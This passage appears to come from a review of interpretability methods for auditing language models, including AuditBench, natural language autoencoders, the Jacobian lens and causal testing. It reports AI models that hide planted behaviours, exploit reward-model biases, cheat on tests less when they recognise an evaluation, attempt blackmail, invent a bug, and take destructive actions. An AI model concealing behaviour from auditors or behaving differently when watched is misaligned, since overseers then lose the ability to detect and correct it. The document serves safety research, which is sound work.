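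Three latents per model is very few to label. But when the researchers claim a 0% false-positive rate, they count only models in which the method found nothing useful, which most people would call misses. They report that usually only the first of the three latents caused the behaviour, so the shortlist's precision was often about one in three. By default, they also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text, although leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

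Other planted behaviours are harder to find. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares a method based on sparse autoencoders with one in which a language model describes the differences between two models' answers. Both methods detected emergent misalignment in a Qwen model, but neither detected that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was female. Instead, they found shorter answers and occasional repetition, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning.

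### Dangers that a comparison misses

Ranking by average change favours features that become active on many tokens, as the toxic persona latent did. If fine-tuning creates a latent that fires with strength 5 on one token in 10,000, its average activation rises by 0.0005. The average for a punctuation latent that goes from 1.00 to 1.01 on every token rises 20 times as much. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that this ranking can find a widespread change in a model's character, but weak evidence that it can find a rare one. A team could instead rank latents by their largest change on any text, but a single odd token could then push a harmless latent to the top.

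If the texts used for the comparison don't contain a backdoor's trigger, the latents that detect the trigger won't activate in either model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) includes a method that examines the changed weights. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly it matches the directions that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to, which could point to a trigger without a prompt that contains it.

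Commercial models go through much longer and broader training than these test models, so far more latents change for harmless reasons. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect rankings by activity to find even fewer relevant latents in that setting, but the rankings can still be informative. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers a comparison of the model's internals during training and logit diff amplification. According to Hua, latents related to evaluations became active more often as training went on, a change that nobody had planted. When researchers suppressed these latents, the model mentioned being tested much less and in some cases misbehaved more, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

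The most serious limit is that a comparison needs a clean earlier model. If a latent for sabotage is equally active before and after fine-tuning, its change is zero and it goes to the bottom of the ranking, however dangerous it is. The toxic persona latent came from a dictionary trained on GPT-4o's base model, so the concept was there before the fine-tuning on bad advice. If the original training had already made that persona active, comparing later versions would have shown nothing unusual. Outside auditors often lack an earlier version of a commercial model, and someone could have tampered with an open model's public base version.

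A team with no clean earlier version could compare the model with one from another developer. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends crosscoders to models with different designs and presents this as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns", which other methods must then check. But two unrelated models differ in many harmless ways, and if both learned the same dangerous feature from similar web text, the comparison would treat it as shared, not as a difference.

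## What do human and AI investigators add to the search?

Rankings and comparisons follow a fixed procedure, but a human or AI investigator can change course during the search. The investigator guesses what might be wrong with a model, chooses a tool to test the guess, and uses the result to revise the guess or try another tool. This doesn't require a clean earlier model or a danger named in advance, but it depends on the investigator having good ideas about where to look.

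Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, describe a successful investigation by an AI agent. They had secretly trained a model to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent looked at which latents were active on some general prompts and saw several about AI governance and criticism of government. It then asked the model about AI policy until it noticed that the model objected to regulation of AI in particular. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the latents.

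### The AuditBench models

AuditBench measures how much each tool helps such an agent. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each show one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, appear only in particular situations.

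The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, then told the model that it was PRISM-4.

Many of the models confessed when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers trained them not to, using two methods. The first trains the model on conversations from which another model has removed the confessions. The second, called KTO, also penalises the original confessions, and it produced models that confessed less often. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

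The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten correct. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each target model, or 896 times per tool. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a successful run could include nine wrong guesses that someone would have to check in a real audit.

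### Success by tool

The tools that helped most require no access to the model's internals. They are three unusual ways of prompting it:

- Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the chat format.
- User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- Prefilling forces the model to start its reply with certain words.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
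|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them all on the target and gives the agent the results. Without it, the three tools were no better than ordinary chat.

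Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, despite their success with AI regulation. Even there, the agent did better with other tools. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with text completion and a helper, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. On models trained on documents, text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time, probably because raw text resembles the documents and the model tends to continue it with something from its training. On models trained on conversations and then trained with KTO to hide the behaviour, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Changing the prompt format might also fail to reveal a hidden behaviour that emerged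 from a commercial model's long, mixed training.

### Why good tools didn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not improve the agent's success rate. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

First, the agent underused its tools. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When it used prefilling, it often chose words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

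The second is that some tools distracted the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and spent many of those questions on Petri's themes, such as self-preservation. They missed behaviours that ordinary chat would have found. Steering towards honesty caused a similar problem, because the steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour.

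Third, recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than thinking of the answer. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. Its active latents included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for that kind of cheating.

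Finding a relevant latent is therefore only part of a search. A team could reduce the first problem by having a helper model write test prompts for every latent on a shortlist, much as AuditBench's helper does for prefilling. The third problem is harder because someone still has to work out how a harmless-looking latent might relate to misconduct.

AuditBench is also a weak test of dictionaries for finding rare features. Its tool used a dictionary made for the original Llama model, so a feature created by the later training might have had no latent. The tool kept the 50 most active latents at each token without comparing them with those active in the original model. To reduce noise, it then discarded any token whose latents did not share a common theme. This step could easily remove a rare dangerous latent that fired alongside unrelated ones.

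The agent was a small model, so a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence. The scoring also excludes anything the researchers did not plant. When they scanned 11,060 transcripts for other problems, they found that many of the KTO models finished their own reply and then invented one from the user. The cause was an error in the training data, which they corrected before retraining the models and repeating the experiments.

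### Turning activations into text

A latent needs a label before an investigator can use it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) skips that step by describing a model's activations directly in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations at one token and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training makes the following error small:

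$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $z$ is a description of it written by the verbalizer $AV$, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate of $h$ from that description. In the open-model versions, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activations. If one leads to an error of 0.2 and another to 0.5, training makes descriptions like the first more likely. Training also adjusts the reconstructor to lower its error on those descriptions. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

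The formula doesn't require the text to make sense, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the descriptions turned into gibberish while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on short analyses by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages and described what a language model would be "thinking about" while predicting the next words. They then penalised the verbalizer for straying too far from its starting point. To test for a code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

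### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs before it released Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka alone at night, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

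This led them to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. The researchers doubt that anyone would have thought to ask whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. To find this by searching with prompts about a named danger, someone would have needed that idea from the start.

In another case, the researchers gave the model a calculator rigged to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the tool. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method that traces the influence of latents also found that the model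 had calculated the answer in advance.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers also looked for signs that the model thought it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the description of any token clearly indicated this. They counted 16% of responses as test-aware in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

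Nobody can check these figures against what the model represents. But the measure rose when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. The measure is better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognises one. In a blackmail test, it was lower than the share of responses in which the model openly mentioned being tested, because 50 random tokens from a long response usually missed the relevant passage.

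### Editing the descriptions

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should make it possible to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet. Its first line ends in "grab it", and Opus 4.6 normally ends the second with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots" with "cheese". They then turned both versions back into activations with the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the two:

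$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}})$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change relative to the length of the original activations. When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, though, and some of the lines made little sense.

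Adding a direction derived from the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt gave a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, without mentioning any particular answer, and steered with the difference at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when steered in a random direction. This result is fragile because the original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear when the researchers used the public version of the model.

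### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Another, of a passage about Korean history, named a historical source that did not appear in the passage. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

A description's claims about the general theme are more reliable than its names and quotations, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more often true. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. An investigator can check claims about the text by reading it, but claims about the model's intentions, which matter most in a safety search, are much harder to check.

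Looking for repetition could also cause investigators to miss rare features. A concept that is active at only one token will appear in only one description, so an investigator who trusts only repeated claims would dismiss it as made up.

### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help an agent find a hidden motive. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had first trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study described 52 supposed biases in the reward models that score answers during training, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. To succeed, the agent had to discover the underlying motive, not just notice the chocolate in recipes.

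Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. If each run had a 12% chance of success, ten independent runs would have a 72% chance of producing at least one correct report, but a team would still have to recognise it among the wrong ones.

The researchers trained both the sparse autoencoder and the NLA on general text that did not include the fictional study. The sparse autoencoder had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none clearly for bias in reward models. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. The NLA had an advantage because the researchers built it from copies of the target model, whose weights already contained what the model had learned from the documents. An auditor could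 build an NLA this way for any model whose weights are available.

The test used only one target model, and the results depended on the layer chosen. An NLA trained on a later layer described individual biases but did not mention reward models. The agent also didn't need the NLA when it could search the early training text that contained the documents. In that case, the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately.

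### Text or a dictionary for a rare feature?

An NLA can describe a concept that is too rare to have its own latent by combining words in its vocabulary, such as "forged" and "export licence". The Oxford study shows that an NLA can sometimes describe something absent from its training text. However, its training minimises average error, so it gets little training in describing features that are rarely active.

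A dictionary lists its latents, so an analyst can search it for one that did not fire on the current prompts. The analyst can also run the dictionary over 10 million tokens to see where each latent fires. An NLA has no list and can only describe activations that someone gives it. It writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so covering the same 10 million tokens would require generating about 5 billion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

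Describing a random sample of tokens takes less compute than describing every token, but it can easily miss a rare feature. If a dangerous feature is active on 10 tokens of a 5,000-token response, a random sample of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including one of them. A team could use a dictionary to pick out unusual tokens and an NLA to describe them, but this would work only if the danger affected the dictionary's output in some way.

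Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of NLA training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words. One example is a backdoored model that cannot state its own trigger, even though other methods can detect it.

### The Jacobian lens

A cheaper way to get words out of activations is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed at Anthropic. It estimates which words the activations at one token make the model more likely to say, either immediately or later:

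$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The derivative measures how a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the model's final layer at the same token or a later one, $t'$. The researchers average this over many tokens in 1,000 texts to get one matrix, $J_\ell$, for each layer. The model's output weights, $W_U$, then convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the investigator reads the highest-scoring tokens.

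An older method, the logit lens, applies the output weights directly to the middle layers. The Jacobian lens corrects for differences in how layers represent the same concept.

The lens is useful for rare features because it has a direction for every word in the vocabulary, even words that never appear in the 1,000 texts. However, each word must be a single token. "Fraud" may be one token, but "export licence" is not, so an investigator would have to infer such a concept from related words.

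Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on several commercial models. In one coding session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug, changed its plan and set out to invent one. The lens showed "panic" at that point and "fake" before any word about deception appeared in the model's text. For a planted-behaviour test, they used the model that exploits biases in reward models. "Reward" and "bias" were often among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a similar model without the hidden motive. The logit lens did not find either word in the model with the motive.

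The lens can also correct a misleading label. For one latent's direction, it gives the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". But the latent fires most strongly on technical and scientific prose, so an automated label based on those texts would probably be "technical exposition". When researchers suppressed this latent in a blackmail test, the number of responses that mentioned a test fell from 28 to 10 out of 50. Applying the lens to a whole dictionary could therefore reveal dangerous latents that have harmless labels, with little extra work.

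The researchers also ablated the lens's directions for words such as "fictional" and "simulation" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the blackmail test. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 responses. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, notes that the ablation may only stop the model from writing that the scenario is fictional, which could in turn change its later reasoning. The reviewer considers the lens good for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them.

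Gurnee and colleagues also had an AI agent assess 18 claims about six transcripts from Opus 4.6, using the lens, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. The lens did slightly better than the sparse autoencoder and about as well as the NLA on four of the six transcripts. But on the Russian reply, the lens showed no Russian words before "vodka", so the agent reached the wrong conclusion. The comparison favours the NLA because the researchers took the correct answers from the NLA study.

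The reviewer's team reproduced several of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 texts, and a rough version for a model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight processors. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better than J-Lens at nearly every layer of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. There is also little evidence yet that J-Lens is a reliable detector. A commenter on the review used it to detect when a model was silently following a hint. It scored 0.746, where 0.5 is chance, and a simple method based on word counts scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the commenter had required in advance.

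### Internal audits of current models

Anthropic now uses evidence from model internals in its safety reports on new models. The June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model represents these actions as transgressive while taking them. Someone reading only the transcript might not be able to tell such an action from an innocent mistake.

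Anthropic's newest models are Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. For the system card, an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for several internal states, including test awareness. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the state to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score for test awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

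If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an investigator who can only talk to it may conclude that it is safe. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, preliminary experiment suggesting that this is a real problem. In a task designed to tempt the model to cheat, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, lowering the rate from 57% to 53%.

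This is a reason to be careful with AuditBench's finding that agents do best without looking inside the model. The researchers trained the AuditBench models to deny their behaviours, but not to stop showing them during a test. Chat and clever prompting might be much less effective against a model that hides its behaviours during tests. Internal tools could help an investigator spot such a model, but a model can recognise a test without hiding anything. As cheema points out, the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little indication of how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, or in which direction.

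## How can a found feature be shown to cause the behaviour?

Investigators often report a latent that was active when the model misbehaved. The latent may have caused the misbehaviour, or it may just represent the topic of the conversation, as "Securities market regulation" did in the insider-trading runs. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent could respond consistently to a concept and still have no function in the model.

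Five tests can help settle the matter. They run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What a pass supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The latent fires specifically on the concept | The label is right | Whether the model uses the latent |
| Attribution links the latent to the output | The latent probably affects this answer | Effects that a linear estimate misses |
| Ablation removes the behaviour | The model relies on the latent here | Whether the latent is enough on its own |
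| Steering at a realistic strength produces the behaviour | The latent's normal activity is enough | Whether it becomes that active in real use |
| The result holds on new prompts | The first examples were not a fluke | Situations unlike any tested |

### Checking the label

In the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, one latent fired on a Python program with a misspelled variable, "rihgt". It could have represented typos, Python errors or something broader, so Templeton and colleagues wrote new inputs to test it. The latent fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on a division by zero and on a call to repeat a word −1 times. The researchers concluded that it represents errors in code generally.

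New inputs like these are useful because the texts on which a latent fires most strongly can be misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) scored labels on a mixture of top-firing and random text fragments, then on random fragments alone. Scores were significantly lower on random fragments alone, though still above the baseline methods' scores. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite earlier work that found a similar problem with single neurons, where a neuron's strongest examples suggested conflicting meanings in different datasets.

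A good label score doesn't even show that the model has learned the concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on the Pythia models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random copies had learned nothing, yet in many settings their latents got label scores similar to those of latents from the trained models.

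This is probably because latents from the random copies tended to fire on only one or a few different tokens. A latent that fires only on the word "poison" is easy to label accurately, even if the network does nothing with the word. Latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not in the random copies. However, the scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing networks in which dictionaries recovered much more structure from trained networks than from random ones. They recommend running a random baseline routinely.

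In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a benchmark of targeted edits to the model's output, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. The second result is more worrying for causal claims, because even an intervention benchmark can fail to distinguish a fully trained dictionary from a partly random one.

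However, one of the restricted versions could still learn a good deal, because it let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction can meet that condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, which a random direction in 2,304 dimensions would almost never have. Both studies show that a good average score for a dictionary is poor evidence about any one latent in it, but neither shows that a particular latent is meaningless.

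### Ablation and its estimate

Ablation tests whether the model relies on a latent. The researcher sets the latent's activity to zero at a token, runs the rest of the model and records how the output changes. If $g(\mathbf{x})$ is the gap between the scores of two possible next tokens, the effect of latent $i$ is

$$\text{ablation}_i = g(\mathbf{x}) - g\big(\mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

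The attribution formula given earlier, $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, g(\mathbf{x})$, estimates this difference from the slope of $g$ at the original activations.

With 300 active latents per token, ablating each one separately in a 1,000-token conversation would take 300,000 runs. Attribution needs only one run and one gradient calculation, so researchers often use it to choose which latents to ablate. On two prompts that Templeton and colleagues checked in full, attribution had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured effect of ablation, compared with only 0.12 for the latents' activity.

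The estimate fails when further increases in the latent's activity no longer change the output. Suppose the gap rises from 0 to 3 as a latent's activity goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 3 at any higher activity. At an activity of 4 the slope is zero, so the attribution is zero, but ablation would remove the whole gap. A team that ablated only the latents with high attribution would miss this one.

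An ablation can also remove a behaviour by damaging the model. To rule this out, the team needs to repeat the ablation on a similar prompt where the latent shouldn't matter. Templeton and colleagues did this after asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Ablating the latents for California and Los Angeles had a large effect on the answer "Sacramento". When the question was about his team's biggest rival, ablating the same two latents had little effect, while the ones for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered. Similarly, ablating a latent for fraud should stop the model from writing a fake invoice but leave its real invoices unchanged.

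### Backup pathways

If ablating a latent doesn't change the behaviour, the latent may still be part of the cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for the part that a researcher has removed. If either of two latents is enough to make a model lie, the model will still lie when only one is ablated, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither is a cause.

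This makes some earlier results hard to interpret. DeLeeuw and colleagues turned deception-related latents up or down, and the model kept lying. Those latents may have been irrelevant, or other latents may have compensated for the change.

The remedy is to ablate related latents together, especially when a large dictionary has split one concept across many latents. Testing every pair on a shortlist of 100 takes 4,950 ablations per prompt, which is feasible, but 12 million latents form 72 trillion pairs, which is too many to test. Ablating a large group takes only one run, but it is more likely to damage the model in other ways, so the comparison with harmless prompts becomes more important.

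### Three clamping tests on Claude 3 Sonnet

Steering sets the latent to a chosen value $c$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Setting $c$ to zero ablates the latent. The part of the activations that the dictionary can't reconstruct stays unchanged. Templeton and colleagues generally clamped a latent at every token and expressed $c$ as a multiple of the highest activity they had observed in it.

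Researchers clamped the latent for unsafe code to five times its maximum while the model wrote a short C program. The program had to copy the text "Hello, World!", which needs 14 bytes of memory: 13 for the characters and one for an end marker. The model reserved 14 bytes without steering but only 13 with it, which creates a security flaw called a buffer overflow. The steered model also never released the memory.

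On its own, this is weaker evidence than it looks. The steered program differs from the normal one only in what it leaves out, including a harmless line break, and a model that had become worse at programming might leave out the same things. Clamping a related latent for backdoors gave a more convincing result, because the model wrote code that general damage would be unlikely to produce. The code opened a network port, sent the user's input to it, and named a variable "socket_backdoor".

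When the secrecy latent was set to five times its maximum, the model planned in its reasoning scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret. This shows that the latent's direction can produce deceptive planning, but not that the latent is responsible for any lie the model tells without steering.

The third test used the latent for internal conflict, which was active just before the model falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. When the researchers clamped this latent to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping a different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer. Clamping either latent can therefore correct the lie, but neither result identifies what caused it. Ablating the conflict latent would show what it contributes at its normal level.

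### Steering beyond normal activity

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp latents outside their observed range to get interesting results. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum. At around 100 times, the output became nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. They suspect that values outside the observed range are needed because related latents normally activate together, so clamping only one requires a stronger activation to produce a similar effect.

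That explanation is plausible, but it limits what the test can show. If a behaviour appears only at five times the latent's maximum activation, the latent's normal activity isn't enough to cause it on its own. When the researchers clamped a latent for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, the model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They say this does not mean the model would produce such abuse when operating normally.

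Setting a latent to a negative value also puts it in a state that no ordinary conversation could produce, because its activity never falls below zero. With the latent for AI assistants set to minus two times its maximum, for example, the model answered "I am a person who is here to help you" when asked who it was.

A more realistic test would start by recording how active the latent becomes in real conversations. The team would then steer it to, for instance, a quarter, a half and all of the recorded maximum, and only at tokens where it might plausibly fire. If the rate of bad behaviour rises steadily over that range, the latent probably matters in use. If nothing happens, the team could raise the whole group of latents that normally fire with it to their recorded levels. The strongest evidence comes from both raising and lowering the latent. For example, raising the toxic persona latent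 made a normal model misbehave, and lowering it made misaligned models behave better.

A failed attempt at steering is weaker evidence than a successful one. In the evaluation of 500 concepts described earlier, prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering with latents at making a model write about a concept. A model may therefore be capable of a behaviour even if steering with a particular latent fails to produce it.

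### Interventions that open a new route

Activation patching is another way to avoid unrealistic values. A researcher runs a model on two inputs and copies some activations from one run into the other. Copying a whole layer's activations uses only values that the model computed. But researchers often copy only the part along one direction, and Makelov and colleagues showed that this can create a state that occurs in neither run.

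Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number $x$ it receives. It computes three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second plus the third. The third number carries $x$ to the output, while the first has no effect on it. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

Suppose the researcher copies from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. Copying the third number changes the output to 5, as it should. But copying along the direction halfway between the first and second numbers changes the hidden state from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This intervention uses a difference in the first number, which does not affect the output, to change the second number, which is normally zero. The researcher might wrongly conclude that this direction carries the signal.

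The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Small, on sentences in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands something to a person whose name the model must supply. Researchers trained a direction inside one processing block to make the model prefer "John" to the correct "Mary". Copying along that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while copying the entire block instead increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

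A direction trained on the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, kept much more of its effect, which fell only from 140.7% to 127.5% when Makelov and colleagues removed the corresponding part. They consider such directions less prone to the problem, which is reassuring for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries because those were trained on the residual stream. But clamping a latent to five times its maximum could still activate something dormant in normal use.

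### The dispute over "illusions"

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Some of the researchers who developed the method for training such directions disagree. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) say that these are real facts about how networks spread information over many numbers. They also object to the evidence from GPT-2, where the patch changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a part matters if patching it removes nearly half of the preference, even if patching it alone rarely changes the answer.

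Wu and colleagues also argue in their reply that the test for an illusion rejects good directions. They applied it to the third number in the toy network, which does carry the signal. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, patching changed the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The change is that small only because they didn't rescale the shortened direction. If it is rescaled to length 1, patching gives the full 5, but so does patching with the misleading direction after the same treatment. The test can't identify the good direction in this network with or without rescaling, so the objection has some merit, although the GPT-2 results don't depend on the toy example.

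*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), the newest work on the question, offers a simpler check. Copying a trained direction often changes the output more than copying the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of a state's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state pushes the output the other way.

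In Tanyel and Ayvaz's main example, copying the whole final state of a small Qwen model moves its judgement of a film review by some amount $T$. Copying only one trained direction moves it by $3T$, so the rest of the state must contribute about $-2T$. The standard objective for training the direction rewards a larger effect. When they changed only the objective, to target $T$ instead, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend copying the whole state first and using that effect as the reference for what the network itself does.

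This problem affects a dictionary's directions less, because training fits them to reconstruct activations rather than to change the output. But a search that steers with 1,000 latents and keeps those with the largest effects still selects for effect size, so the same reference is useful here too.

### Random directions of equal size

A large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes. A steering test therefore needs a control that pushes equally hard in directions with no known meaning:

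1. Steer with the latent and record the length of the change, $|c - f_i(\mathbf{x})|\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert$.
2. Draw $B$ random directions and scale each to that length.
3. Add each one at the same layer, on the same tokens and prompts.
4. Count how many of them produce the behaviour at least as often as the latent does.

If that count is $r$, the p-value, which is the chance of a result this strong if the latent were no different from a random direction, is

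$$p = \frac{r+1}{B+1}$$

As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, a test that compares the feature with $B$ random directions cannot give a p-value below $1/(B+1)$, so it needs at least 20 directions to get below 0.05.

The printed examples from Claude 3 Sonnet compare steered outputs with normal ones. For the unsafe-code latent, they don't show how often steering equally strongly in a random direction makes the model leave out a byte.

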